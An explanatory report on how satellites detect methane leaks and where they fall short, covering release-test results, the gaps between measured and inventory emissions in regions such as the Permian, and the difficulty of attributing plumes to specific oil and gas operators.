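Across all satellites, analysts who relied on machine-learning software reported methane in 19 percent of blank images, compared with 4 percent for other analysts. Most of that gap came from Sentinel-2 and Landsat. The difference was not statistically significant for the more sensitive instruments.

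These results don't include MethaneSAT. The researchers carried out 12 releases for it before the satellite failed in June 2025, but its team submitted no estimates, and the researchers say they never got a clear reason. MethaneSAT's main product was regional totals, which releases from a single stack cannot test, but the releases would have shown whether it could find and measure individual plumes.

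Adam Brandt of Stanford is the senior author of the 2025 study and a co-author of the two earlier Arizona papers. He declared in the 2024 paper that he sits on an advisory committee at Carbon Mapper, which had the best results in the latest test. His role gives little reason to doubt those results, because Carbon Mapper's analysts submitted their answers before seeing the meter readings.

### Knowing where to look

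In the Arizona tests, the analysts knew where the gas would come from. In 2022 they had the exact coordinates of the site, the dates and a rough upper limit on the release rate. The 2025 preprint describes teams looking for methane around the known release site, and GHGSat's software traced each plume outwards from the source. SRON, the Dutch space research institute, said it could see some faint plumes at the stack that it would not have reported with confidence in ordinary monitoring.

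Knowing where to look makes the task much easier. A GHGSat image covers an area 12 km across, which can be divided into 900 squares, each 400 metres wide, or about the size of a small plume. Suppose that random noise looks like a plume in 1 percent of these squares. An analyst who checks only the square with the stack will see a false plume in one image out of 100, on average, while one who searches the whole area will see nine per image. Excluding those false plumes requires a stronger signal, so the analyst will miss fainter leaks.

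Some noise follows features on the ground. In one GHGSat image from 2022, Sherwin and colleagues found patches over a pond and along a highway that were as strong as the real plume, which came from a release of 400 kg an hour. GHGSat had marked the pond as a likely error, and an experienced analyst can often recognise such patches by comparing them with a photograph or with an image from a day without a leak. Confusion is more likely at a real gas plant, with its tanks, roofs and pipework, than at a stack in an empty desert.

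The thresholds from these tests therefore apply best to checking a site that someone already suspects. They are probably higher for finding unknown leaks, though nobody has measured by how much. Sherwin and colleagues recommend tests with several possible source locations.

### Where satellites cannot see

Cloud limits satellite coverage more than anything else. Even at Casa Grande, the Arizona test site, where there is very little cloud, GHGSat lost 42 of its 107 overpasses to it in 2025, and Tanager lost 5 of 45. In 2022 GHGSat discarded every image with any cloud in it, while other teams correctly found plumes through gaps on cloudy days. The problem is worse in the Appalachian gas fields of the eastern United States and the Williston Basin in the north, because they are much cloudier than the Permian. If two basins leaked equally, satellites would find more leaks in the less cloudy one.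 Sharon Wilson, who directs the campaign group Oilfield Witness, said in the National Herald's *Satellite analysis identifies US as 'super-emitters' of planet-heating methane* that she had watched releases that satellites failed to detect, particularly under cloud.

The instruments also miss leaks that happen at night, and most of the overpasses in the 2025 test fell between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. High latitudes get little usable light in winter, and snow makes this worse because, although it looks bright, it reflects little shortwave infrared, as do forest and open water. On steep or patchy ground, brightness varies from pixel to pixel, which can hide a plume or look like one.

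Wind thins a plume by carrying the gas away faster. In the 2025 test, the dedicated satellites were right more than 90 percent of the time in winds of up to 6 metres a second, and slightly less often in stronger winds. Satellites such as PRISMA, which separate light into many wavelengths but were not built for methane, began to lose accuracy above 3 metres a second. In the strongest winds, teams detected only the largest releases.

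Satellites miss sources below their detection threshold, even in perfect weather. Sherwin and colleagues used 2019 emissions from well sites in the New Mexico part of the Permian to calculate how much methane an ideal fleet of satellites would find if it covered every area all the time. The fleet would find 20 percent of the emissions with a threshold of 1 tonne an hour, 62 percent with 200 kg an hour, and 83 percent with 30 kg an hour. These are upper bounds, since no real fleet has such complete coverage. The shares would be much smaller in a basin with lower emissions, such as the Denver-Julesburg in Colorado. The emissions that satellites miss come from many small sources, including wells that produce little gas. An area flux mapper can include these sources in a regional total but can't identify the individual sites.

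### Leaks that come and go

Many large releases are intermittent. A pressure valve opens and closes again, or the flame on a flare goes out until someone relights it. If a leak is active for a fraction *p* of the time, and a satellite takes *n* clear images at moments unrelated to the leak, then

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a leak is active 5 percent of the time, each satellite look has a 95 percent chance of missing it. The chance that 20 looks all miss it is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance of at least one sighting is 64 percent. If half of those looks are cloudy, the remaining ten have a 40 percent chance of catching it. With 40 clear looks, the chance is 87 percent. A 95 percent chance of seeing the leak requires 59 clear looks, which takes more than a year at one look a week, even without clouds.

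This calculation assumes that the satellite never misses an active leak. If it detects an active leak nine times in ten, the chance of seeing it in 20 looks drops from 64 to 60 percent. A more serious assumption is that the looks are independent. The 64 percent figure is for a leak that occurs at random moments, day and night. If the leak instead runs for 18 days without a break, which is about 5 percent of a year, 20 looks spread evenly over the year are almost certain to catch it, because they are about 18 days apart. If it runs for 72 minutes every night, which is also 5 percent of the time, daytime looks will never catch it.

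The same arithmetic is less discouraging for a whole region. If 100 sites each leak 5 percent of the time, one clear image of all of them will show about five plumes, and 20 images will show about 64 of the sites leaking at least once. A few images can give a fair idea of how many sites are leaking at any moment, even though they miss most of the sites that leak during the year.

### Blank images and yearly totals

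An image without a plume shows only that no source was leaking above a certain rate when the image was taken. That threshold depends on the day's wind and light. The site may have had a smaller leak at the time, or it may leak at other hours.

Several blank images in a row are better evidence, but how much better depends on the site's history. In a study covered by the National Herald article, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked US oil and gas sites by their emissions. Three of the ten largest emitters had no plume in their most recent satellite observations, which the researchers took as a sign of improvement. They may be right, but a site that leaks visibly half the time, at random, has a one in eight chance of giving three blank images in a row even if nobody repairs anything.

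A single image of a plume does not give a yearly total. A leak of 1 tonne an hour looks the same in the image whether it runs all year and emits 8,760 tonnes, is active 5 percent of the time and emits 438 tonnes, or lasts only two hours and emits 2 tonnes.

To estimate a site's yearly emissions, an analyst needs a count of the clear images that show no plume, as well as a list of plumes. Suppose a satellite takes 20 clear images of a site at random times, and three of them show plumes that average 1 tonne an hour. The best estimate is then 0.15 tonnes an hour, or about 1,300 tonnes a year. Three plumes in 20 images are consistent with a site that leaks anywhere from 3 to 38 percent of the time, so the yearly total could be between about 280 and 3,300 tonnes, not counting errors in the measured rates.

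Satellite measurements also overestimate the average emission rate of leaks close to the detection threshold. Noise makes some plumes look stronger than they are and others weaker. The weakened ones go undetected, so analysts measure mainly the ones that noise has strengthened.

Large surveys have the same limits. Two advocacy groups, Gas Leaks Project and Earthworks, used 50 images from Tanager to count 166 major leaks in New Mexico's part of the Permian between January 2025 and April 2026. Each image captures little more than an instant, and together they cover "a decimal-point percentage" of the study period, according to Earthworks' Andrew Forkes-Gudmundson, quoted in *Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks at New Mexico Oil and Gas* (Redfern, 2026). He is right that the survey must have missed many other leaks. The images also don't show how long the 166 leaks lasted, so they can't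 be used to calculate how much gas escaped in total.

### Could an operator hide from a satellite?

An operator could easily avoid detection by some satellites. Landsat and Sentinel-2 follow fixed orbits with published schedules, and the Arizona researchers had to predict overpasses to time their releases. A manager could delay planned venting, such as emptying a length of pipe before repairing it, until the satellite has passed. But operators can't time accidental leaks they don't know about, such as one from a stuck hatch.

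Satellites that operators point on request are harder to avoid. Their orbits are mostly predictable too, but a company on the ground doesn't know whether anyone has asked for an image of its site. Even the Arizona researchers, who were in contact with the satellite operators, were surprised in 2022, when Maxar pointed WorldView-3 at their site on a public holiday without telling them and a Chinese satellite arrived at a rescheduled time. IMEO now draws on more than 35 satellites, according to Carbon Mapper, and avoiding them all would be impractical.

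Venting at night would be simpler, because no instrument that relies on reflected sunlight can detect it. The release tests don't show whether any operator does this. Sensors that sample the air directly don't need sunlight. Those in the French test, most of them carried by drones, detected leaks of less than 1 kg an hour, but the test took place at TotalEnergies' own site with the company's cooperation.

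## How do measured methane emissions compare with reported ones?

Measured methane emissions are usually higher than reported ones, but the gap depends on the region and on which reported figure researchers use. In the Permian Basin, the best-documented case, the measured figure is about four times the official one. In regions that produce mainly oil, it is often lower.

Reported figures come from both companies and governments. EPA collects companies' own figures through its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. It also compiles a separate Greenhouse Gas Inventory, the national estimate that the United States submits to the United Nations. That estimate is based on equipment counts, production data, emission factors and some of what companies report. Researchers have mapped it, producing a gridded inventory that they can compare with satellite data region by region. Outside the United States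 they often use EDGAR, a global inventory compiled by the European Commission's research centre. Most published comparisons use such inventories, so they don't directly test any one company's figure.

### Ultra-emitters in 2019 and 2020

In *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters*, the first worldwide survey of very large methane releases, Lauvaux, Giron and colleagues (2021) searched TROPOMI images from 2019 and 2020 and found more than 1,800 large plumes. They attributed about 1,200 of these to oil and gas, mostly along major pipelines and over the largest producing basins. The largest releases reached several hundred tonnes an hour.

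TROPOMI passes over once a day, so the researchers had to estimate how long each release lasted. If the same plume appeared on consecutive days, they assumed the release lasted 24 hours each day. Otherwise they estimated the duration from the plume's length and the wind. The total depends heavily on these assumptions.

After correcting for cloudy days, Lauvaux and colleagues estimated that ultra-emitters released methane equal to 8 to 12 percent of the oil and gas emissions listed in national inventories. The abstract of the final version, *Global assessment of oil and gas methane ultra-emitters* (2022), gives the total as about 8 million tonnes a year. Inventories left these emissions out because they came from equipment failures and maintenance, which standard emission factors don't cover. Including them would roughly double Turkmenistan's oil and gas figure and add about 5 percent to the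 US figure.

The study omitted offshore fields, which TROPOMI cannot observe well, and the Permian, where methane from many sources merges and hides individual plumes. It also omitted all of the far more numerous sources that emit less than about 25 tonnes an hour, TROPOMI's detection threshold. The inventories were therefore probably missing more than 8 to 12 percent. Finding out how much more required measuring the total emissions of whole regions, which MethaneSAT did in 2024 and 2025.

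### MethaneSAT's 45 regions

In February 2026, MethaneSAT published an assessment of 45 regions that together produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. The assessment used more than 221 scenes from the satellite's roughly one year of operation. Overall, measured methane emissions from oil and gas were 50 percent higher than in the EDGAR and EPA inventories.

The overall figure combines inventory underestimates in some regions with overestimates in others. Measured emissions were three times the inventory figure in regions where gas supplies at least 20 percent of the energy produced, but averaged 30 percent below it where gas supplies less.

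Suppose the inventories list 100 tonnes an hour, 35 from the regions that produce more gas and 65 from the oil regions. If the published averages apply to group totals, measured emissions would be three times as high in the first group, or 105, and 30 percent lower in the second, or about 45, for a total of about 150. The regions with more gas would then account for 35 percent of the emissions in the inventories but 70 percent of those MethaneSAT measured. A global inventory could therefore be close to the right total but badly wrong about where the methane comes from.

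In Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, Rob Jackson, a Stanford earth scientist who was not involved in the assessment, noted that it had not been peer reviewed and gave a single intensity for each basin without a margin of error. He still thought the main result agreed with more than a decade of earlier research. Steven Hamburg, the project's leader, said peer-reviewed papers with ranges would follow.

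### Six regions in detail

The peer-reviewed paper by Williams and colleagues (May 2026) gives these ranges for six regions, using 33 scenes. The table shows their central estimates. The loss rate is methane emitted as a percentage of methane marketed, and the energy intensity is kilograms of methane per gigajoule of oil and gas.

| Region | Total methane (tonnes an hour) | Share from oil and gas | Loss rate | Energy intensity | Comparison with inventories |
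|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permian, US | 454 | 90% | 2.6% | 0.16 | Oil and gas about 4 times EPA's figure |
| Eagle Ford, US and Mexico | 114 | 70% | 2.4% | 0.21 | Oil and gas about 4 times EPA's figure in the US part |
| San Joaquin, US | 127 | 24% | 12.1% | 0.42 | Oil and gas about twice EPA's figure |
| Amu Darya, Turkmenistan | 188 | 52% | 2.9% | 0.40 | Total more than 5 times two global inventories |
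| Amu Darya, Uzbekistan | 192 | 52% | 3.7% | 0.51 | Oil and gas similar to two global inventories |
| Zagros Foldbelt, Iran and Iraq | 251 | 81% | 18.6% | 0.16 | Total similar to EDGAR or lower |

The Permian fits the pattern of the 45 regions, even though Williams and colleagues class it as oil-dominant and the inventory figure there is far too low. The two publications divide regions differently. Williams and colleagues call a basin oil-dominant if oil supplies more than half of its energy, while the February assessment puts any region with at least 20 percent gas in the group where emissions were three times the inventory figure. The Permian meets both definitions, since its loss rate and energy intensity together imply that gas supplies about 40 percent of its marketed energy. In the Zagros region gas supplies only about 6 percent, and the inventory is about right or too high, as in the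 other oil regions. Uzbekistan is an exception, since it produces almost entirely gas but its measured oil and gas emissions are similar to the inventory figures.

Williams and colleagues also advise caution about emissions from other sectors. The inversion can spread small false emissions across a scene. These may add up to 15 percent, and most are attributed to farms. They may partly explain why farm emissions in the Permian appear to be four times EPA's figure, but they are too small to explain the gap in oil and gas.

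### What the fourfold figure in the Permian compares

MethaneSAT's estimate of methane emissions from Permian oil and gas is 408 tonnes an hour, with a 95 percent range of 303 to 516, averaged over scenes from 2024 and 2025. EPA's inventory figure is 104 tonnes an hour, but it is for 2020. When Gizmodo asked about the gap for *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*, EPA's press office replied that the satellite data did not overlap in time with any methane data the agency had published.

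The objection is correct, and growth in production since 2020 could explain part of the gap. In *Satellite-derived methane emissions reveal persistent gaps in global oil and gas mitigation*, Omara, Williams and colleagues studied 34 MethaneSAT regions and scaled the 2020 inventory in line with production, which raised the combined total by about 25 percent. The same increase would raise EPA's Permian figure to 130 tonnes an hour, and the measured figure would be about three times as high instead of four. Permian production may have grown faster than the average across those regions. But even if EPA's figure rose by half, to 156 tonnes an hour, MethaneSAT's central estimate would be 2.6 times as high, and the bottom of its range would still be almost double.

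An older satellite estimate is closer in time to the inventory. A 2020 study cited by Lauvaux and colleagues used the TROPOMI satellite instrument to estimate that Permian oil and gas emitted 2.7 million tonnes of methane a year, or about 308 tonnes an hour. This is three times EPA's figure for 2020, so most of the gap existed before the recent growth.

The inventory also covers every hour of the year, while MethaneSAT took a small number of daytime images. If crews vent gas mainly during working hours, these images will overstate the daily average. Williams and colleagues found that leaving out any single scene made little difference, and their Permian estimate is close to recent ones from TROPOMI. But TROPOMI also needs daylight, so it would have the same bias.

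### Intensity and the 0.2 percent goal

MethaneSAT's loss rates for the 45 regions range from about 0.6 percent to more than 20 percent. Only three regions that produce mainly gas had rates below 1 percent: Hassi R'Mel in Algeria, and the Appalachian and Haynesville basins in the United States. In the six regions Williams and colleagues studied, the lowest rate was 2.4 percent, or 12 times the 0.2 percent goal in the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter.

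The charter's goal is for companies' upstream operations, but Williams and colleagues also include midstream sources, such as pipelines and processing plants, in a basin's loss rate. Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project traced 105 of their 166 plumes in New Mexico to midstream operations, according to Big Gas Polluters' *New Data Shows How New Mexico Can Leverage Satellites* (2026). Even if midstream sources produced two-thirds of the Permian's emissions, the rest would amount to a loss rate of about 0.9 percent, more than four times the goal. The basin also includes companies that have not signed the charter. No operator in Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan or Iran takes part, so a high rate in those countries doesn't show that a signatory is not on track to meet the goal.

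Loss rates also look extreme where companies sell little gas. The Zagros region's rate is seven times the Permian's, yet both regions emit 0.16 kg of methane per gigajoule of energy sold. The Zagros sells mainly oil, which the loss rate excludes.

Omara and colleagues calculate that for a field producing only gas, the 0.2 percent goal equals about 0.03 kg of methane per gigajoule. By this measure, the Permian and the Zagros both emit about five times the goal, while the lowest of MethaneSAT's 45 regions emits roughly 0.04 kg per gigajoule. No region met the goal on either measure, but some came close on the energy measure.

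### New Mexico and Texas

The Permian spans New Mexico and Texas, which have very different rules on methane. In 2021, New Mexico adopted regulations that restrict venting and flaring and require operators to check regularly for leaks and to capture 98 percent of their gas by the end of 2026. According to Inside Climate News, Texas has no comparable methane rules, and companies can easily get exemptions from its limits on flaring.

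Williams and colleagues estimate a loss rate of 1.3 percent on the New Mexico side and 3.1 percent on the Texas side. Oil and gas operations emit 67 tonnes of methane an hour in New Mexico and 338 in Texas. Within the Delaware, a sub-basin that crosses the border, the geology of the two sides is more alike, but the loss rates still differ, at 1.0 percent in New Mexico and 2.8 percent in Texas. EPA's inventory is also less accurate in Texas. Measured methane from all sources was about ten times EPA's figure in Reeves County, Texas, and about twice EPA's figure in New Mexico's Eddy and Lea counties.

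MethaneSAT credits New Mexico's rules with a "powerful benefit". They probably help, but the data cannot separate their effect from that of other differences, such as the age and output of the wells or the availability of pipelines. The change over time is also hard to interpret. TROPOMI data cited by Williams and colleagues show New Mexico's loss rate falling from 4.5 percent in 2019 to 2.1 percent in 2023, but gas production grew during that period. If production slightly more than doubled, the loss rate would have fallen by that much even if emissions stayed the same.

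Charlie Barrett of Oilfield Witness, who films leaks with an infrared camera, told Inside Climate News that he had seen no progress in New Mexico's part of the basin, where flares were still common. His observations and a lower loss rate could both be right, since an expanding industry can emit less per unit of gas while running many leaking sites.

### The share from low-producing wells

Areas with less than 7 percent of oil and gas production emitted 40 percent of the methane in the production-only parts of eight major US basins, according to MethaneSAT's calculations. These areas emitted about nine times as much methane per unit produced as the rest.

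Studies of individual wells show a similar pattern. ProPublica's *Trump Plans to Protect Methane-Leaking Stripper Wells. This Billionaire Donor Will Benefit* reports that the United States has 700,000 stripper wells, which each produce very little. Together they supply 6 percent of the country's oil and gas, but recent studies attribute roughly half of the sector's methane to them. MethaneSAT classifies areas rather than wells, so its figures needn't match these exactly.

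Old wells are often in poor repair and rarely inspected, so an average emission factor can be too low for them. EPA's reporting programme is also designed for large facilities, so an inventory can leave out emissions from many of these wells even if every large company reports correctly.

### Aircraft surveys and national totals

Aircraft surveys have also found more methane than official figures show. A research jet measured emissions over 12 US oil and gas basins and found about five times what EPA reports, according to EcoPortal's *Un jet científico sobrevoló 12 cuencas de petróleo y gas* (2026). Williams and colleagues compare their results with those from MethaneAIR, an airborne counterpart to MethaneSAT that flew in 2023. In the Permian, MethaneAIR found a loss rate of 2.4 percent, and Williams and colleagues found 2.5 percent within the basin's boundary. In the Eagle Ford, the rates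 were 2.0 and 1.9 percent. The two sets of rates use slightly different measures of production. Their agreement is encouraging, but the instruments and methods have much in common, so a shared error could affect both.

*Colorado's oil and gas industry is vastly underestimating methane emissions* (Oldham) reports that university researchers and the state health department surveyed well pads by aircraft in a $3.25 million project and found at least twice as much methane as company inventories listed. Colorado has required companies to find and repair leaks since 2014, so inventories can be inaccurate even in a state with long-standing rules. Officials plan to correct company figures using the difference between estimated and measured emissions.

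The finding doesn't necessarily undermine Colorado's projection that the industry will meet its targets for cutting greenhouse gases by 2030. As with OGCI's claimed cut, a percentage reduction can be right even when the reported totals are too low, as long as the inventories miss the same share of emissions each year.

The gap is smaller for the United States as a whole than for the Permian. One recent estimate, cited by the National Herald, puts national oil and gas methane emissions about 64 percent above EPA's figure. This is compatible with emissions five times EPA's figure in 12 basins if those basins make up only a small part of EPA's national total. Their share would be about 16 percent if EPA's inventory is right everywhere else. The studies may also have used different EPA figures.

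Satellite data can also be used to check national reports. The Salata Institute's *Worldwide inference of national methane emissions by inversion of satellite observations* (2025) summarises a Harvard-led study that estimated methane emissions for 161 countries. Slides from the Salata Institute (2025) compare the results with the 15 largest emitters' reports to the United Nations. Estimated methane emissions from oil and gas were 10.1 million tonnes a year higher than reported, including 4.2 million in the United States, 2.8 million in Venezuela and 1.9 million in China. The researchers used the countries' own reports as their starting estimates, so some gaps may be larger than they appear where satellite data are sparse.

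The Permian alone could account for much of the US gap. The difference between MethaneSAT's 408 tonnes an hour and EPA's 104 comes to about 2.7 million tonnes over a year, nearly two-thirds of the 4.2-million-tonne gap, though the measurements are from different periods.

The IEA's latest report gives no sign that methane from fossil fuels has begun to fall. It ranks China as the largest emitter in 2025, mainly because of coal, followed by the United States and Russia, according to *Doi sateliți au dezvăluit fenomenul dezastruos produs de un gaz invizibil*, a Romanian article based on CNN's reporting. These findings don't disprove OGCI's claim that its twelve members cut their methane intensity by 62 percent, because those companies can improve while others get worse, and the claim doesn't cover coal mines.

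### Whether the gap shows that companies misreported

The American Petroleum Institute did not dispute MethaneSAT's numbers in the reply that Inside Climate News published. Its spokesperson said the industry was "working every day to meet rising energy demand while reducing methane emissions". That may be true, but emissions can fall and still be well above what the inventory lists.

Satellite and aircraft measurements are strong evidence that the reporting method is faulty. Totals calculated from equipment counts and emission factors repeatedly turn out to be wrong, by amounts that vary widely between regions. The measurements do not by themselves show that any company made a false statement, since a company can follow EPA's rules exactly and still report too little. In oil regions the inventories are too high, which is evidence against concealment as a general explanation, because companies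 trying to hide emissions would have no reason to overstate them.

Evidence from New Mexico comes closer to testing individual companies' reports. State rules require operators to report all venting and flaring, but few of the 166 leaks that Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project identified appear in those reports, according to Redfern. An operator may have known about a release and failed to report it, or may never have noticed it. The campaigners may also have failed to match a plume with an existing report. The state's Oil Conservation Division says it compares satellite observations with operators' reports to decide whether a case needs further review.

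In March 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate's environment committee, opened an investigation into the Permian discrepancy. The committee's announcement, *Whitehouse Investigates Alarming Mismatch Between Reported Methane Emissions and Actual Methane Emissions*, describes EPA's inventory as company-reported emissions, which is not quite right. His letter to EOG Resources (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026) more accurately calls the inventory "informed by industry-reported data".

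Whitehouse wrote to the basin's eight largest producers: EOG, ConocoPhillips, Occidental, ExxonMobil, Diamondback, Devon, Chevron and Mewbourne. He asked each for its current estimate of its methane emissions in the Permian, how it measures them and what it is doing to reduce them, with answers due by 1 April. Those estimates would give outsiders company figures to check, but outsiders cannot check them against MethaneSAT's regional data because the companies' wells are too intermingled.

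## Can a methane plume be traced to a company?

A methane plume often can't be traced to a company. In a September 2026 study of three US gas basins, researchers found a potentially responsible operator for only about a third of the plumes. A satellite such as Tanager can show which patch of ground the gas came from, but identifying the company requires maps, permits and leases, which may be missing, vague or out of date.

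### From a plume to an operator

An analyst first locates the origin of the plume, normally its upwind end, where the methane is densest. Tanager's 30-metre pixels can narrow the origin down to one facility or, according to Carbon Mapper, even one piece of equipment. A single TROPOMI pixel can contain several operators' wells, so analysts can only list candidates until a finer instrument finds the same leak. Redfern reports that draft rules in New Mexico would let outside groups notify companies that have a facility within 50 metres of a super-emitter. That distance is less than two Tanager pixels, so a small error in locating the origin could lead a group to notify the wrong company or miss the right one.

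The analyst then matches the plume's origin to a site on a map, first identifying the industry, because coal mines and landfills also produce large plumes. In one gas basin, about 80 percent of the large plumes satellites detected came from coal mining, according to a study covered by the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT. Maps of oil and gas equipment are incomplete in much of the world. The first version of Global Energy Monitor's methane emitters database, in November 2023, attributed plumes to coal mines worldwide but to oil and gas sites only in North America, according to the *Global Methane Emitters Tracker methodology*.

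Missing maps matter less where a state company dominates the industry. State-owned companies in Turkmenistan, Iran and Venezuela accounted for 23 of the 25 largest oil and gas plumes in a global ranking for 2025, according to Greenpeace USA's *Energy Transfer Flare*.

Once an analyst has identified a facility, a permit, lease or government register should name the operator, but official records do not always link an emission to a facility, and several leases can lie close together. Even an accurate record may name only the company that runs the site. Suppose three companies own 50, 30 and 20 percent of a gas plant, and the one with 30 percent operates it. Analysts would attribute a plume there to that company if they went by operator, and to all three if they went by ownership. OGCI's intensity figure covers only the sites its members operate, so by the same rule the other two owners could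 leave this plant out of their own figures.

The last step is to check who operated the site on the day of the image. If the site has been sold since then, an analyst who looks it up may find the buyer's name instead. SEJ's *Here Are America's Top Methane Emitters. Some Will Surprise You* summarises a press investigation which found that small private drilling companies were becoming the country's biggest emitters, often by buying high-polluting sites from larger firms. Such a sale lowers the seller's reported emissions even if nobody repairs a leak.

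### The UCLA study and its corrections

The September study, UCLA Law's *Methane Made in America*, highlights fifteen of the highest-emitting sources in the Permian, Appalachian and Haynesville-Bossier basins. The researchers searched public records for the operators behind 1,097 oil and gas plumes that Tanager had detected between January 2025 and June 2026. A gas processing plant near Shreveport, Louisiana, operated by the pipeline company Energy Transfer, ranked first with an average of 1.56 tonnes of methane an hour. At that rate, it would release about 13,700 tonnes in a year, roughly what a producer marketing 10 billion cubic metres of gas could lose from all its sites under the 0.2 percent goal.

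The averages come from Carbon Mapper. *Spotlight on the Top 25 Plumes in '25* (UCLA STOP Methane Project, 2025) explained, for an earlier ranking, that they include every observation of a source, even those that found no emissions. This accounts for intermittent leaks, but an average can still depend heavily on one image. The second-ranked site, in Eddy County, New Mexico, averaged 1.55 tonnes an hour. Tanager detected three plumes there, the largest at 5.4 tonnes an hour on 22 April 2026. If the satellite observed the site six times, that plume alone contributed 0.9 of the 1.55 tonnes.

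UCLA needed three attempts to name the operator of this site (UCLA STOP Methane Project, *New Details Revealed*, 2026). The first version of the list named Delaware Basin Midstream. On 18 September, after receiving information from the industry, the researchers changed the entry to "undetermined". They had little more than coordinates, since the site had no street address and no business listing nearby. Then a tip led them to an EPA register that listed a "Ross Draw Compressor Station" at about the right place, but no operator. Earthworks had linked the station to EOG Resources, a Houston oil and gas producer, and two New Mexico state documents, from 2022 and January 2026, listed EOG as its operator. UCLA named EOG on 6 October.

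The evidence for EOG is good, though it doesn't quite settle who operated the site on 22 April. The more recent document predates the largest plume by about three months, and a sale in between is possible but unlikely. Because of an early guess, a published list of the country's worst methane sources apparently named the wrong company for a time. On 18 September UCLA also named TC Energy as the potentially responsible operator of the seventh-ranked site. The sixth, in Howard County, Texas, still had no named operator in October.

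Tom Pyle, president of the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group that favours oil and gas, criticised the study in *Advocacy Masked as Science Is Used by Greenpeace to Target Companies*. He pointed out that the researchers could confidently match fewer than a third of the sources and that they conceded some matches might be wrong. The Eddy County correction supports his second point. But a low matching rate alone is no reason to distrust the matches, because researchers who refuse to guess will leave more plumes unnamed. In a similar survey of the Appalachian Basin, Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project named likely companies for more than half the plumes. They may have had better records or accepted weaker evidence.

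The low matching rate is a bigger problem for rankings of companies. The researchers linked 75 plumes to Energy Transfer, three times as many as to the next company, according to the National Herald. That is about a fifth of the plumes with a named operator, but only 7 percent of all 1,097 plumes. If two companies leak equally, the one whose sites are easier to identify in public records will have more plumes linked to it. Energy Transfer is also very large, and Pyle says its technicians inspected 835 facilities in 2024. To judge whether it leaks more than its competitors, an outsider would need to know how many of each company's facilities Tanager had observed, and how often.

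### Plumes and state filings in New Mexico

In October 2026, Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project went further and compared plumes with what operators had told the state. Their data on 166 leaks at 121 New Mexico facilities come from the same satellite as UCLA's, and the two areas overlap, so the studies are not independent evidence about which sites leak. The comparison with state filings makes the New Mexico study more direct than a basin total, because a plume at a named facility on a known date can be checked against that facility's own report. MethaneSAT's figure for the Permian can show that reported emissions are too low overall, but every operator there can say that someone else emitted the unreported methane.

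The groups made three such comparisons, which are summarised on Big Gas Polluters, a website run by a coalition that includes both groups. Only 2 percent of plumes at facilities with state air permits coincided with an excess emission that the operator had reported. Among facilities that had filed venting and flaring data, 10 percent reported a significant event on the day of the plume. Among facilities that filed monthly totals, 47 percent reported venting no gas in the month of the plume.

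The last figure is the most damaging, because a short release might be too small to count as a significant event but should still appear in a monthly total. A zero could also mean that the plume came from a neighbouring site or that the operator didn't notice the release. Or the gas may have escaped through an unlit flare, and the operator could have recorded it as flared rather than vented. That record would still be false about what reached the air, but this is a different kind of error from leaving the gas out.

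The 2 percent figure is weaker evidence of missing reports. New Mexico's air permits limit other chemicals that escape along with methane, so a methane plume does not by itself show that a facility exceeded its permit. Capital & Main, which published Redfern's article, withdrew a statement that operators had reported 11 of the leaks. Geoff Bromaghim of the Gas Leaks Project, who co-wrote the study, had told the publication that this was ultimately a question for state regulators. Most of the leaks appear to be unreported, but it is less certain that operators broke the rules.

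### What the companies had published, and how they replied

EOG reported a "strong sustainability performance" for 2025 and said it had met earlier emissions targets ahead of schedule. A company can meet a target for its total emissions and still have a very large release at one station, so a plume of 5.4 tonnes an hour doesn't disprove EOG's claim about its targets. EOG had the second-largest single release in the New Mexico study. When asked about the study, a spokesperson told Capital & Main, "I don't anticipate we will contribute to the story."

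Energy Transfer had published accounts of its inspections but did not respond to questions about whether the Shreveport plant was venting methane deliberately or had a leak. Pyle, defending the company, wrote that in 2024 it surveyed 11,500 miles of pipeline with lasers and carried out 3,400 inspections at its 835 facilities. These figures measure inspection effort rather than emissions. The inspections average about four per facility a year. If they were evenly spaced, a leak that began at a random time would run for about six weeks, on average, before the next inspection. At 1.56 tonnes an hour, it would release around 1,700 tonnes.

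Targa Resources, which together with Energy Transfer had the most entries in the New Mexico study, did not respond to Capital & Main either. Pyle says Targa's electric compressors avoided nearly 25 million tonnes of greenhouse gases over ten years. That figure compares the company's emissions with what they would have been if it had used gas-powered equipment, so measurements of escaped methane can't verify it.

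Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, whose facility near Shreveport ranked tenth on UCLA's list, replied that it had reduced its emissions in recent years, that releasing methane during inspections and maintenance was part of safe operations, and that the facility complied with state and federal rules. This may all be true. Crews do empty pipes before working on them, and a planned release looks the same from orbit as a leak from a broken valve. But legal releases still add to the company's methane total, so complying with the rules on releases doesn't show that its reported figure was high enough.

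Companies can also reasonably object that a release was brief. Project Canary (2026), which sells methane monitoring to the industry, analysed 15-minute readings from 940 US production sites. It counted an event whenever a site's emissions rose above their usual level, and found that events lasting three days or less produced about 75 percent of the emissions from all events. Project Canary has a commercial interest in showing that occasional surveys are inadequate, and it doesn't identify the sites, so outsiders can't compare its data with any operator's report. Still, the finding is a good reason not to estimate a site's annual emissions by multiplying a single plume's hourly rate by the hours in a year.

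The objection is weaker when a satellite repeatedly finds plumes at the same site. UCLA Law's *Spotlight on the Top 10 Largest Persistent Methane Plumes in 2025* (2026), an earlier list, included only sites with at least three detections, where satellites had found methane in at least half of their observations. Tanager detected emissions at the Spears gas plant near Encinal, Texas, all five times it observed the site in 2025 and three more times in August and September 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Environmental group documents potential 'super-emitter event' in gas release near Laredo* (2026). If a plant emitted at random half the time, five observations would all detect emissions only about 3 percent of the time. This evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because a few plants among hundreds would have such a run by chance, and campaigners look for those plants.

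An Earthworks thermographer filmed gas escaping from the Spears plant on 9 November 2026. His infrared camera picks up other compounds, such as benzene, as well as methane. Earthworks said only that the release may have exceeded 100 kg an hour. Howard Energy Partners, the plant's main owner, did not respond to the radio station. Even repeated detections can't show whether a plant is faulty or vents routinely under a permit.

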